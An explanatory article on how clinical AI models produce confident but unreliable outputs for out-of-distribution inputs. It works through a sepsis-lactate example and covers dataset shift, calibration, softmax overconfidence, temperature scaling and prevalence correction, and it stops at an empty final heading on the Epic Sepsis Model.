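# Out-of-distribution inputs in clinical AI: how unfamiliar data become confident clinical outputs

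## From patient data to clinical recommendation: the steps and the terms

A clinical AI model takes data about a patient, such as a mammogram, a heart tracing or a set of blood results, and returns a number. Hospitals use these numbers to decide whom to recall after screening, whom to refer to a specialist and which patient on a ward needs a doctor now. Developers fit the model to the records of past patients, and the accuracy they publish often comes from similar records. A later patient may differ from all of those past patients. The hospital may have bought a new scanner, or a new disease may have appeared since the developers collected their data. Unless someone has added a separate check, the model still returns a number that looks like any other.

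Researchers call an input of this kind out-of-distribution, or OOD. It comes from a different distribution than the development data, the data used to train the model, calibrate it and set its threshold, so the model's measured performance may not hold for it. In *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI*, Azizmalayeri (2026) found that predictions were worse for OOD patients in two clinical uses, benchmarking intensive care units and predicting falls. Average performance can look good even when a minority of patients gets poor predictions.

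A very small model makes it easier to see where such errors enter. Take an invented one for sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. Its only input is lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise in severe illness:

log-odds of sepsis = −3 + 0.8 × lactate (in mmol/L)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A lactate of 2 gives log-odds of −1.4, or a probability of about 20%. A lactate of 6 gives log-odds of 1.8, or about 86%. The system alerts when the probability is at least 50%, which corresponds to a lactate of 3.75 or more. Suppose the developers fitted the model to adults who came to one emergency department with a suspected infection.

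### The chain of steps

The chain begins with a measurement. Laboratories calibrate their analysers and run control samples, so the reported lactate is normally close to the true one. They have no particular reason to check whether that number still means what it meant to the model's developers, although the model depends on this. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists new measuring devices first among the things that can disrupt a clinical model. One example in its supplement is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. Both older and newer assays may be working perfectly, but the older ones came back positive almost only in heart attacks, while the newer high-sensitivity ones are positive in a variety of conditions.

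Whether anyone takes the measurement also carries information. The same supplement cites a finding by Agniel and colleagues that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order contributed more to a predictive model than the result did. If a hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone instead of only in patients who look ill, a lactate of 4 will also appear in patients who don't look ill. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this kind of change in measurement practice clinical presence shift, and shows that it can alter both the recorded inputs and their relation to the outcome while the patients stay the same.

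Preprocessing comes next. Software converts units, resizes images, fills gaps and matches each field in the hospital's records to an input of the model. Engineers test this when they install the system, then assume that data will keep arriving in the same form. A healthy lactate of 2 mmol/L is 18 in mg/dL, the other common unit. If the software passed on the 18 without converting it, the sepsis model would output a probability above 99.99%. Real cases are subtler. In one, described in Finlayson and colleagues' supplement, an intensive-care mortality model suddenly lost accuracy when new records software stored identical measurements slightly differently.

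Reports of clinical trials often describe these early steps incompletely. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* introduced the CONSORT-AI checklist in 2020, under which trialists should report how they acquired and preprocessed the inputs, what minimum standard the data had to meet, and what happened to patients whose data did not meet it. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, reviewed 65 trials and found that 74% met the item on eligibility criteria for input data and 63% met the item on handling poor-quality input. Both figures are generous because the reviewers counted "not applicable" as a pass. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found that none of the 72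 trial reports to which the item on poor-quality input applied covered it fully. However, they required an answer to every sub-question, and most of their trials tested large language models, so the two reviews' results are not directly comparable.

The model is a formula that normally stays fixed after release. Developers check it by holding back part of their data as a test set. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) point out that performance on this set often fails to represent performance on new clinical data. A stronger check is external validation, which means evaluating the model on people from another location, period or setting (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*). It still covers only the places and years chosen for study. Readers also cannot always tell whether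 the model in a trial is the one now on sale, because only 20% of the trials in Martindale and colleagues' review reported the algorithm's version.

The model outputs a score, and the operating threshold turns that score into a yes or no. Van Calster and colleagues argue for setting the threshold on medical grounds. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Using a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each woman with cancer who gets the operation she needs. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds between 5% and 40%. Likewise, the sepsis model's threshold of 50% implies that one false alarm does as much harm as one correct alert does good, which few doctors would accept. At a threshold of 10%, the model would alert at a lactate of about 1 or higher, which a great many healthy people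 have. These calculations assume that about 10% of patients who score 10% actually have the condition.

Above the threshold, the system issues an alert or a recommendation, and a clinician decides whether to act on it. All 65 trials in Martindale and colleagues' review met the reporting items on what the output was and how it was used in decisions. It is harder to assume that clinicians can tell when to distrust an alert. A silent failure is a wrong output that carries no sign of being less reliable than the others, so clinicians cannot tell from the screen that they should distrust it.

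The last step is the outcome, which is also the standard for judging the whole chain. For sepsis, this standard is unreliable because hospitals use several competing definitions. A model that matches one hospital's diagnoses may look inaccurate at another only because the two define sepsis differently.

### Measures of performance

Suppose 1,000 people come to the emergency department with a suspected infection, and 200 of them have sepsis. The model alerts for 100 people, 70 of whom have sepsis.

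- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition for whom the system alerts: 70 of 200, or 35%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without it for whom the system stays silent: 770 of 800, or 96%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are correct: 70 of 100, or 70%.

All of these depend on the threshold, but discrimination does not. Discrimination is the extent to which scores rank patients with the condition above those without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for a model that ranks patients no better than chance and 1 for a model that ranks them perfectly.

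The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss gross errors in the probabilities. If the −3 in the sepsis formula were changed to −10, every patient would keep the same rank and the AUC would not change, but a lactate of 6 would give a probability of about 0.5% and no alert. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about ADNEX, noting that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would get advice against advanced surgery.

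Calibration catches this kind of error. With Y = 1 for a patient who has the condition, a model is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

for every value p that the score takes. Of the patients with a score of 20%, 20 in 100 should have sepsis. The formula leaves its most important condition unwritten, which is the population over which the probability runs. "This model is calibrated" is an incomplete sentence. "This model is calibrated for adults with suspected infection in this emergency department, in these years" is a claim that someone can test.

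The difference between discrimination and calibration can affect who is selected for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two models of cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and the NICE Framingham model 0.776, so they discriminated about equally well, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2. Systematic reviews nevertheless find that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

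Calibration is measured across groups of patients, so a model can be right on average for everyone with a score of 86% and badly wrong for a few unusual patients among them. Giving the correct risk for every possible combination of inputs would be a much stronger property, a goal that Van Calster and colleagues call utopian.

### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Dataset shift means that the joint distribution of the input X and the outcome Y differs between the data used to develop the model and the data it now receives. Three forms are common.

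In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of the outcome for a given input stays the same. For example, a model of heart risk moves from general practice to a specialist hospital where more patients smoke and have diabetes, but patients with the same risk factors have the same risk in both places. A perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated under this shift. Castro and colleagues explain that this requires development data that cover the range of the new inputs. If no emergency patient had a lactate above 8, those records contain no evidence that the slope of 0.8 still holds at 15.

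In prevalence shift, the share of patients with the condition changes, but the condition looks the same in those who have it. Suppose the sepsis model is moved to a ward where 40 patients in 1,000 have sepsis instead of 200, and lactate levels are distributed as before in both septic and non-septic patients. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the model now alerts for 50 of the 1,000 patients, 14 of them correctly, so its positive predictive value falls from 70% to 28%. The probabilities it displays are also too high. The pre-test odds of sepsis have fallen from 1:4 to 1:24, a factor of six, and by Bayes' rule the true odds at every score fall by the same factor. For a patient with a lactate of 6, the odds fall from about 6:1 to about 1:1, a probability of 50%, but the screen still shows 86%.

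In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input implies a different probability of the outcome. Finlayson and colleagues report that the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis-alert model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that different standards of care or unrecorded factors can have the same effect. Strictly, a prevalence shift also changes what an input implies, as the ward example shows. To distinguish the two when a disease causes the findings, *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses "concept shift" only for a change in how the disease appears.

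Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that whether a new mix of patients affects a model's discrimination or its calibration depends on the direction of cause. Diagnostic models usually infer a cause from its effects, such as sepsis from a raised lactate. A new mix of patients then tends to change the prevalence, which disrupts calibration but leaves discrimination intact. Prognostic models predict a later outcome from present traits, and for them discrimination tends to change while calibration holds. It follows that if both measures stay the same at a new hospital, its patients probably did not differ much, and the validation has shown less than it seems to. A registry of cardiovascular models gave the theory some support, since AUC varied more between validations for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. But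 only 16 of the 1,170 validations that van Amsterdam could use concerned diagnostic models, so there was little data for that side of the comparison.

Data from real hospitals rarely shift in only one way at a time. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases at Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset. The patients' ages also differed. Prevalence alone is not a safe way to predict the direction of a model's error. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on data in which 31% of patients had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, although 44% of patients there had the disease, which might suggest that it would underestimate risk.

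### Hard, mismeasured and unfamiliar cases

People often run together several different reasons for doubting a score, and the sepsis model helps to separate them.

The first example is an ordinary emergency patient with a lactate of 3.8 and a model score of 51%. The case is hard but familiar, and the model is working as it should. About half of such patients have sepsis, and lactate alone cannot show which ones do, so the sensible response is another test.

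A second patient has a true lactate of 2, but the blood sample stood for hours in a warm room. The blood cells kept producing lactate, so the analyser reports 6 and the score is 86% instead of 20%. This patient resembles those in the training data, but the measurement is wrong. A fresh sample would correct the error, but someone has to suspect it first, and a reading of 6 is common enough to pass most checks on input quality.

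Suppose a patient has just had a long epileptic seizure, which can also raise lactate. The reading of 6 is accurate, so repeating the test will not help. But the developers' records contain only people with a suspected infection, so they don't justify giving this patient a score of 86%. The spoiled sample and a typical patient with sepsis get the same score, so a high score does not show that the input resembles those records.

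The categories can overlap. The lactate of 18 caused by the missing unit conversion is a processing error and is probably also unlike anything in the development data.

An input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), only relative to a particular model. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) defined the familiar group differently across experiments on intensive-care records. In one, they treated patients older than 70 as familiar and everyone younger as OOD. In another, they treated one whole database as familiar and a second database as OOD. A man of 60 can therefore be OOD for one model and familiar to another. The paper uses "near-OOD" for small departures from the familiar data and "far-OOD" for large ones.

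Definitions of OOD vary in how much an input must differ from the training data. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) observes that some researchers count only entirely new classes, such as a disease absent from training, while others include changes of style, context or domain. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, puts images with the same labels but altered features into a separate group, "covariate-shifted in-distribution". The broad usage suits clinical work better, since a new scanner can worsen a model's performance without any new disease. One awkward consequence is that every patient on the low-prevalence ward counts as an OOD input, although no single lactate value there would look unusual and the change is visible only in the group as a whole.

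An OOD input does not always produce a wrong answer. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say that a model's performance on such inputs is not guaranteed. A 2026 review of skin imaging, *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, cites a contest in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy, its average accuracy across the diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar images to 58.8% on a more varied set. The drop was serious, but many of the answers were still right. The sepsis model can also be right about unfamiliar inputs. A lactate of 20 in a patient with septic shock may lie well outside the emergency department's records, yet the model correctly returns a probability above 99.99%. It wrongly returns the same probability when a lactate of 20 comes from an overdose of metformin, a diabetes drug.

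## Why a high probability does not show that an input is familiar

The sepsis model returned a probability above 99.99% both for the patient with septic shock and for the patient with a metformin overdose. Because of how models compute probabilities, such a high figure does not show that the developers fitted the model to many similar patients, although a clinician could reasonably assume that it does.

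### From a raw number to a probability

Most classifiers first combine the inputs into one or more raw numbers, called logits, which can take any value. A fixed function then converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1.

For a yes-or-no question there is usually one logit, z, and the function is the logistic:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The log-odds are defined as z = ln(p/(1 − p)), so p/(1 − p) = e^z, and solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the sepsis model, z = −3 + 0.8 × lactate.

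Without the unit conversion, the software passes on a healthy lactate of 2 as 18, which raises z from −1.4 to 11.4 and the probability from 20% to about 99.999%. Each of the 16 extra units adds 0.8 to the log-odds, so together they multiply the odds of sepsis by e^12.8, or about 360,000. The logistic curve is almost flat at such high values of z, so the screen would show practically the same probability for a lactate of 18, 50 or 500.

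The reverse error is harder to notice. A version of the model built for mg/dL would have a slope of about 0.089 instead of 0.8. A very ill patient with a lactate of 54 mg/dL (6 mmol/L) should get a probability of 86%. If the laboratory sends the result in mmol/L, as 6, the model returns 8%, which looks like an ordinary low score.

When there are several possible answers, the model computes one logit for each and usually applies the softmax function:

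probability of answer k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a chest X-ray model chooses between pneumonia, heart failure and a normal chest, and its logits are 4, 1 and 0. The softmax converts these to probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The three probabilities always add up to 100%, even if the input is an X-ray of a hand. They depend only on the differences between the logits, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same probabilities, although all three are much lower. *MedFormer-UR* (2026), which proposes an image classifier with a separate measure of uncertainty, states more generally that softmax probabilities express a relative preference among classes, not the amount of evidence behind it.

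Some models instead give every finding its own logistic function. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, did this for pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around it). Both probabilities can then be low, but a doctor will take this to mean that the patient has neither condition, not that the image is unsuitable for the model. The sepsis score also has no value for "this patient is unlike the ones in the records", because values near 0% mean no sepsis, values near 100% mean sepsis and 50% means even odds.

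Adding "none of these" as an extra answer does not catch every unfamiliar input. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two real classes, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the real classes. A hospital would face the same difficulty, because it would need examples of diseases and equipment faults it has not yet encountered.

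### Far from the development data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of neural networks becomes more certain as inputs move away from the development data. This happens even though neural networks are much more flexible than the sepsis formula.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The networks in the theorem connect these units using only weighted sums and similarly simple operations. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is therefore a linear formula, like the sepsis model but with more inputs. The points where units switch divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formula.

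The proof takes an input x and multiplies all its values by a growing number α, so that the input travels outwards along a straight line. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave it and come back later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the logit of class k is

α × (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k holds the slopes for that class in that region and a_k is a constant. The class with the steepest slope along the line pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. The softmax depends on exactly these differences, so the probability of the leading class approaches 100%. If that class gains 0.2 on its only rival for each unit of α, and the constants are equal, the lead is 10 at α = 50 and the probability is already about 99.995%.

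The theorem has one condition, that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak, and a normally trained network seems unlikely to violate it. The result holds for almost every direction, except those in which two classes tie. It does not cover transformers, which many newer imaging models use, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. It also does not cover radial basis function networks, whose logits shrink with distance from stored training examples. The same paper shows that these networks return almost equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

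To measure how far inputs must be from the training data to produce high confidence, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor, α, until the network was 99.9% confident. Confidence here means the probability that a model assigns to its top answer. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

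*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extended the argument to cases where only one measurement is extreme, as with a unit error. It showed that, under mild assumptions, a ReLU network's certainty approaches a fixed level as that measurement grows without limit. The level may be below 100%, but once the certainty is close to it, a more extreme measurement barely changes the certainty.

Ulmer and Cinà had already seen the practical effect in intensive-care data. In *Trust Issues* (2020), they and Meijerink tested models that predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. They multiplied one randomly chosen input variable by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set, then measured how well the models' uncertainty separated the corrupted records from the intact ones. They repeated this 100 times for each factor. For most models, the AUC fell as the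 corruption grew and ended far below 0.5, the level of random guessing, which meant the models were more certain about the corrupted records than the intact ones. Two of the neural methods did not show this pattern, but one of them, a Bayesian neural network, was much worse at predicting death.

The test was milder than a real unit error in one respect. The researchers computed 42 inputs from each clinical variable, such as its minimum and mean over different periods, and corrupted only one input at a time. A wrong unit would change most of the 42.

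The theorem is much less informative about medical images because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be scaled outwards forever. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly apply to inputs with such limits. When they forced the scaled noise images back into the valid range, over 98% still got a confidence above 95%. But clinical models receive scans rather than noise, and an image from a new scanner has pixel values in the same range as one from the old scanner and may differ from it only slightly.

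Hein and colleagues tried to fix this by retraining their networks to give low confidence on noise. This lowered confidence on some unfamiliar images but not others. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar small photographs with different labels, it stayed at 76%.

Decision trees, which many models of hospital records use, instead give a constant output as an input moves far beyond the training data. A tree applies a series of tests to the inputs and returns the share of training patients with the condition among those who had the same test results. Suppose the last test in a sepsis tree is whether lactate exceeds 4, and 60 of the 80 training patients above that value had sepsis. The tree then returns 75% for a lactate of 4.5, 18 or 1,800. Boosted trees, which add up many small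 trees, also become constant beyond the last threshold for an input. This prevents the score from climbing towards 100%, but a score of 75% still doesn't show that every training patient had a lactate far below 1,800.

It is less clear whether trees still give better probabilities under realistic shifts. *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios* (2025) tested boosted trees on numerical descriptions of medical images. It reports that their average calibration error stayed at about 0.12 when the imaging protocol or the outlining of the region changed. It also reports that under severe shifts the error rose to between 0.25 and 0.30 for models that used all the available features, but stayed below 0.15 for models restricted to features that were stable across protocols. The choice of inputs seems to have mattered more than the use of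 trees.

### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar features

Most unfamiliar inputs in a hospital are near the development data, and a different mechanism matters more for these. The earlier layers of a neural network turn an image into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer computes the logits from those features alone. Training rewards features that separate the known classes from each other, but it does not reward keeping information that would separate those classes from anything else.

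A network can learn to tell a cat from a truck without learning what makes a cat different from a dog. Li and colleagues showed this by training a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then giving it images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector based on distances between features separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537. If two images have the same features, every later step gives the same result for both, including the softmax and any correction to its output.

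The same can happen with chest X-rays. A model trained to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs may learn little about pneumonia except that it appears as a white patch, because that is enough to tell the two apart. A tumour can also appear as a white patch. If the development data contained no tumours, the model could give one the same high probability of pneumonia as a textbook case.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar in real X-rays. They trained two networks on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and tested them on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. They used heat maps to see which parts of the image most influenced confident predictions of pneumothorax. For one network, the influence was concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 correct predictions and in all eight false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many cases in the Stanford data were caused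 by inserting a catheter on the right side, so the network learned a location instead of the condition. The numbers are small and heat maps are only a rough guide to how a network works, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Records from unfamiliar patients can also overlap with the training data. Ulmer and colleagues removed whole groups of patients from training and then checked whether the models were less certain about them. The models were less certain about newborns, who differed from adults in most measurements, but not reliably so about groups defined by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission. When the researchers left out emergency admissions, the models' uncertainty identified them barely better than chance. A hospital would have seen confident scores for these patients, even though the AUC for predicting their deaths was only 0.71 to 0.74, compared with about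 0.85 on the ordinary test set.

Confidence carries some information about familiarity. In Hein and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on new pictures of its own classes and 80% on house numbers. But the confidence scores for the two groups overlapped, so a cut-off low enough to accept 95% of the familiar pictures also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

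### Calibration is an average

Requiring calibrated probabilities is not enough to solve the problem. A calibrated model's probabilities are right only on average, so overestimates for some inputs can cancel out underestimates for others.

Suppose 1,000 patients all receive a score of 0.80. Of these, 900 are the kind of patient who dominated the development data, and 774 of them, or 86%, have the condition. The other 100 come from a group that was rare in those data, and only 26 of them have it:

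0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.80

The model is perfectly calibrated at this score across both groups combined, but it overstates the smaller group's risk by a factor of three. If the model is used at a different hospital, where that group makes up half of the patients with this score, only 56% of all patients with the score will have the condition. The score will then be too high overall, although the risk within each group has not changed.

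*Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term grouping loss for the error that remains within groups after a model has been calibrated. It found substantial grouping loss in modern image and text networks, including one image network, ConvNeXt, in which it was larger than the calibration error. Calibration can be measured from scores and outcomes alone, but grouping loss is much harder to measure because it depends on each individual's true probability, which nobody observes. The paper therefore estimates a lower bound.

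Expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, does not reveal this problem. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. The 1,000 patients above would contribute an error of zero.

A model can be perfectly calibrated if it gives every patient the average risk, but that prediction doesn't help anyone choose a treatment. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* found a less extreme version of this problem. Models developed using data from similar patients were often both better calibrated and more useful, but for one group of patients the more useful models were those that predicted a wider range of risks.

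### Temperature scaling and its limits

Developers often correct a network's probabilities after training. The standard method comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Research from 2005 had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated, but Guo and colleagues showed that this was no longer true of the much larger networks of their time. A 110-layer network was more accurate than an older five-layer one, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

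Guo and colleagues suggest that training makes networks overconfident, though they did not claim to have proved the cause. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by pushing the probabilities closer to 100%. In one of their experiments, this extra training lowered the error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities worse.

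Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, T, before the softmax. Developers choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit data held back from training. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. With T = 2, the chest X-ray model's probability of pneumonia falls from 93.6% to 73.6%. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the answers does not change.

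A single number cannot correct familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately. The sepsis model shows why:

| Lactate passed to the model | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| 6 | 86% | 71% | 54% |
| 18 (unit error) | 99.999% | 99.7% | 76% |

A temperature of 2 hardly changes the probability for the unit error. A temperature of 10 lowers it to 76%, but the model then gives nearly the same probability for a healthy lactate as for a dangerous one. Hein and colleagues also point out that changing the temperature does not get around their theorem, because dividing a lead that grows without limit by a constant only delays the probability's approach to 100%.

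Guo and colleagues stated that the method assumes the training, calibration and test data all come from the same distribution. Two years later, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) presented a large benchmark of what happens to accuracy and calibration when that assumption fails. Ulmer and colleagues took its results to suggest that some methods are fairly robust, but objected that artificially corrupted data are a poor guide to what happens in hospitals.

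More recently, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied real shifts in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, training 420 models on eight tasks. Four of the tasks were medical: breast density on mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina, and tissue slides with different staining. For single models, the most reliable improvement came from adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration data. With these photographs, ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data.

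The improvement often came with worse calibration on familiar data, including in the chest X-ray, retina and tissue slide tasks. We would expect this if the texture photographs mainly lead to a higher temperature, which lowers the model's confidence for every patient. The benefit also disappeared when Roschewitz and colleagues averaged several models. Starting from a large pretrained model helped more consistently, on both familiar and shifted data.

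Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when developers calibrate a model at one hospital and deploy it at another. They fitted temperatures on the Stanford X-rays and applied them unchanged to the Boston ones. Calibration error barely changed, and for pleural effusion one network had an error of 0.181 both before and after. Average confidence on wrong answers rose in all four combinations of network and condition, in one case from 0.72 to 0.76.

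That last result is less surprising than it looks, because all four fitted temperatures were below 1, which raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. It is more useful to know that fitting to the Stanford data raised confidence at all, even though the same networks had an AUC 7 to 13 points lower in Boston. Only 202 images were available for fitting the temperatures, so another sample might have given different values. Part of the error may also come from labelling, because Zhang and colleagues counted uncertain findings as positive in training and left them out of the test.

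More flexible corrections depend on the same assumption. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) recalibrated five models of chronic kidney disease with isotonic regression, which fits a rising step-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. The calibration error was 0.000 on internal data but exceeded 0.68 for every model on outside data, where the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, about the level of chance. The outside data were a demonstration set of 100 intensive-care patients, used as a stress test, so these figures do not estimate how the models would perform in a clinic. They do show that zero calibration error on internal data does not guarantee a low error elsewhere.

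### Noisy outcomes and missing knowledge

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about a prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the outcomes. About half of emergency patients with a lactate of 3.8 have sepsis, and more records of lactate would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. The sepsis model's developers had no records of patients who had just had a seizure, and collecting some would reduce this uncertainty. In medical imaging, *MedFormer-UR* lists image noise and disagreement between experts as sources of aleatoric uncertainty, and rare diseases and scanner changes as sources of epistemic uncertainty.

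A single score can represent aleatoric uncertainty well. If half of the patients with certain measurements have sepsis, 50% is the correct score for them. But the score does not separately indicate how many such patients were in the developers' data, so a score of 50% might be based on 10,000 patients or none.

Comparing several models makes the difference visible. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating groups of models, describes two extreme cases. In one, all the models return 50%, so they agree that the outcome is uncertain. In the other, half return almost 100% and half almost 0%, so each is confident but they contradict each other. The average is 50% in both. Li and colleagues give the formula that separates them:

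total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement between the models

Uncertainty here means entropy, which for a yes-or-no question ranges from 0 bits when the answer is certain to 1 bit when the odds are even. If all the models return 50%, their average is 50% and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If half return 99% and half return 1%, the average and the total are the same, but each model's own entropy is about 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic. Someone who sees only the average cannot tell which case applies.

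*What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) shows the same ambiguity in the softmax output of one model, using artificial data with a known answer. The entropy reached its maximum both at a point where three outcomes were equally likely and at a point far from the data, where the outcome was practically certain but the model lacked information. So even when a model becomes less confident about an unfamiliar input, its score does not show why.

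Researchers describe this limitation in slightly different ways. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects statements from the literature. According to some, softmax captures only aleatoric uncertainty, while according to another, it reflects total uncertainty without separating the aleatoric and epistemic parts. On either account, nobody can determine epistemic uncertainty from the score.

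If a hospital sent every case with a score near 50% to a specialist because the prediction is uncertain, it would mostly select difficult but familiar patients. Li and colleagues observed the same problem with photographs that show several objects. Networks gave uncertain predictions for these familiar pictures because more than one label was correct, and measures of uncertainty separated them from unfamiliar pictures with an AUC of only about 0.6.

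Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not identify unfamiliar inputs. Unlimited data on cats and trucks would determine a network's parameters exactly and remove the disagreement between models, but a dog would still be unfamiliar. In their experiment, which fitted a simple final layer on fixed features, detection got worse as the training data grew. The argument is strongest for models of that kind, because familiar data can fully determine their few parameters. More flexible models could agree about every cat and truck and still disagree about dogs, but only if their features retained some of the information that distinguishes dogs from cats and trucks.

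## New patient populations and hospitals

A hospital that buys a clinical model usually treats patients who differ from those in the development data. The disease may be more or less common, and patients may have more additional illnesses. Doctors may also order tests earlier or define the disease differently. These differences tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a drop in performance. The effect of prevalence is the easiest to calculate.

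### Prevalence and the prior-odds correction

If 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of them have the condition, the test finds 90 of the 100 who have it and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 who don't. Its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is therefore 50%. If only 1% have the condition, the test finds 9 of 10 and wrongly flags 99 of 990, so its positive predictive value falls to about 8% (9 of 108).

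Bayes' rule gives a way to correct a model's probabilities for such a change. For a patient with measurements x,

odds of the condition = prevalence odds × likelihood ratio of x

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common x is among people with the condition than among people without it. If this ratio is the same at both hospitals, only the prevalence odds differ, and the new hospital can correct every probability without retraining the model:

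new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

In the example, a positive result at 10% prevalence means odds of 1:1. At 1% prevalence, the odds before testing fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11, so the odds after a positive result fall to 1:11. This is a probability of about 8%, which matches the direct count.

In a logistic model, the correction changes only the constant. When the sepsis model moved from the emergency department to the ward, the prevalence odds fell by a factor of six. The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, so the corrected formula is

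log-odds of sepsis = −4.79 + 0.8 × lactate

A lactate of 2 now gives a probability of 4% instead of 20%, and the system alerts at a lactate of about 6 instead of 3.75.

This correction is valid only if the likelihood ratio stays the same. The ratio would change if the ward admitted many people after major surgery, which can raise lactate without infection. A lactate of 6 would then be weaker evidence of sepsis than it was in the emergency department, and even the corrected probability of 50% would be too high. The hospital also needs to know its own prevalence, which depends on how it defines sepsis.

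Applying the correction to the wrong kind of model can also do harm. Heart disease is more common at a hospital with more smokers, but the heart-risk model described earlier still gives the right probabilities there, so raising them would overstate patients' risk.

### The Epic Sepsis Model: definitions and timing

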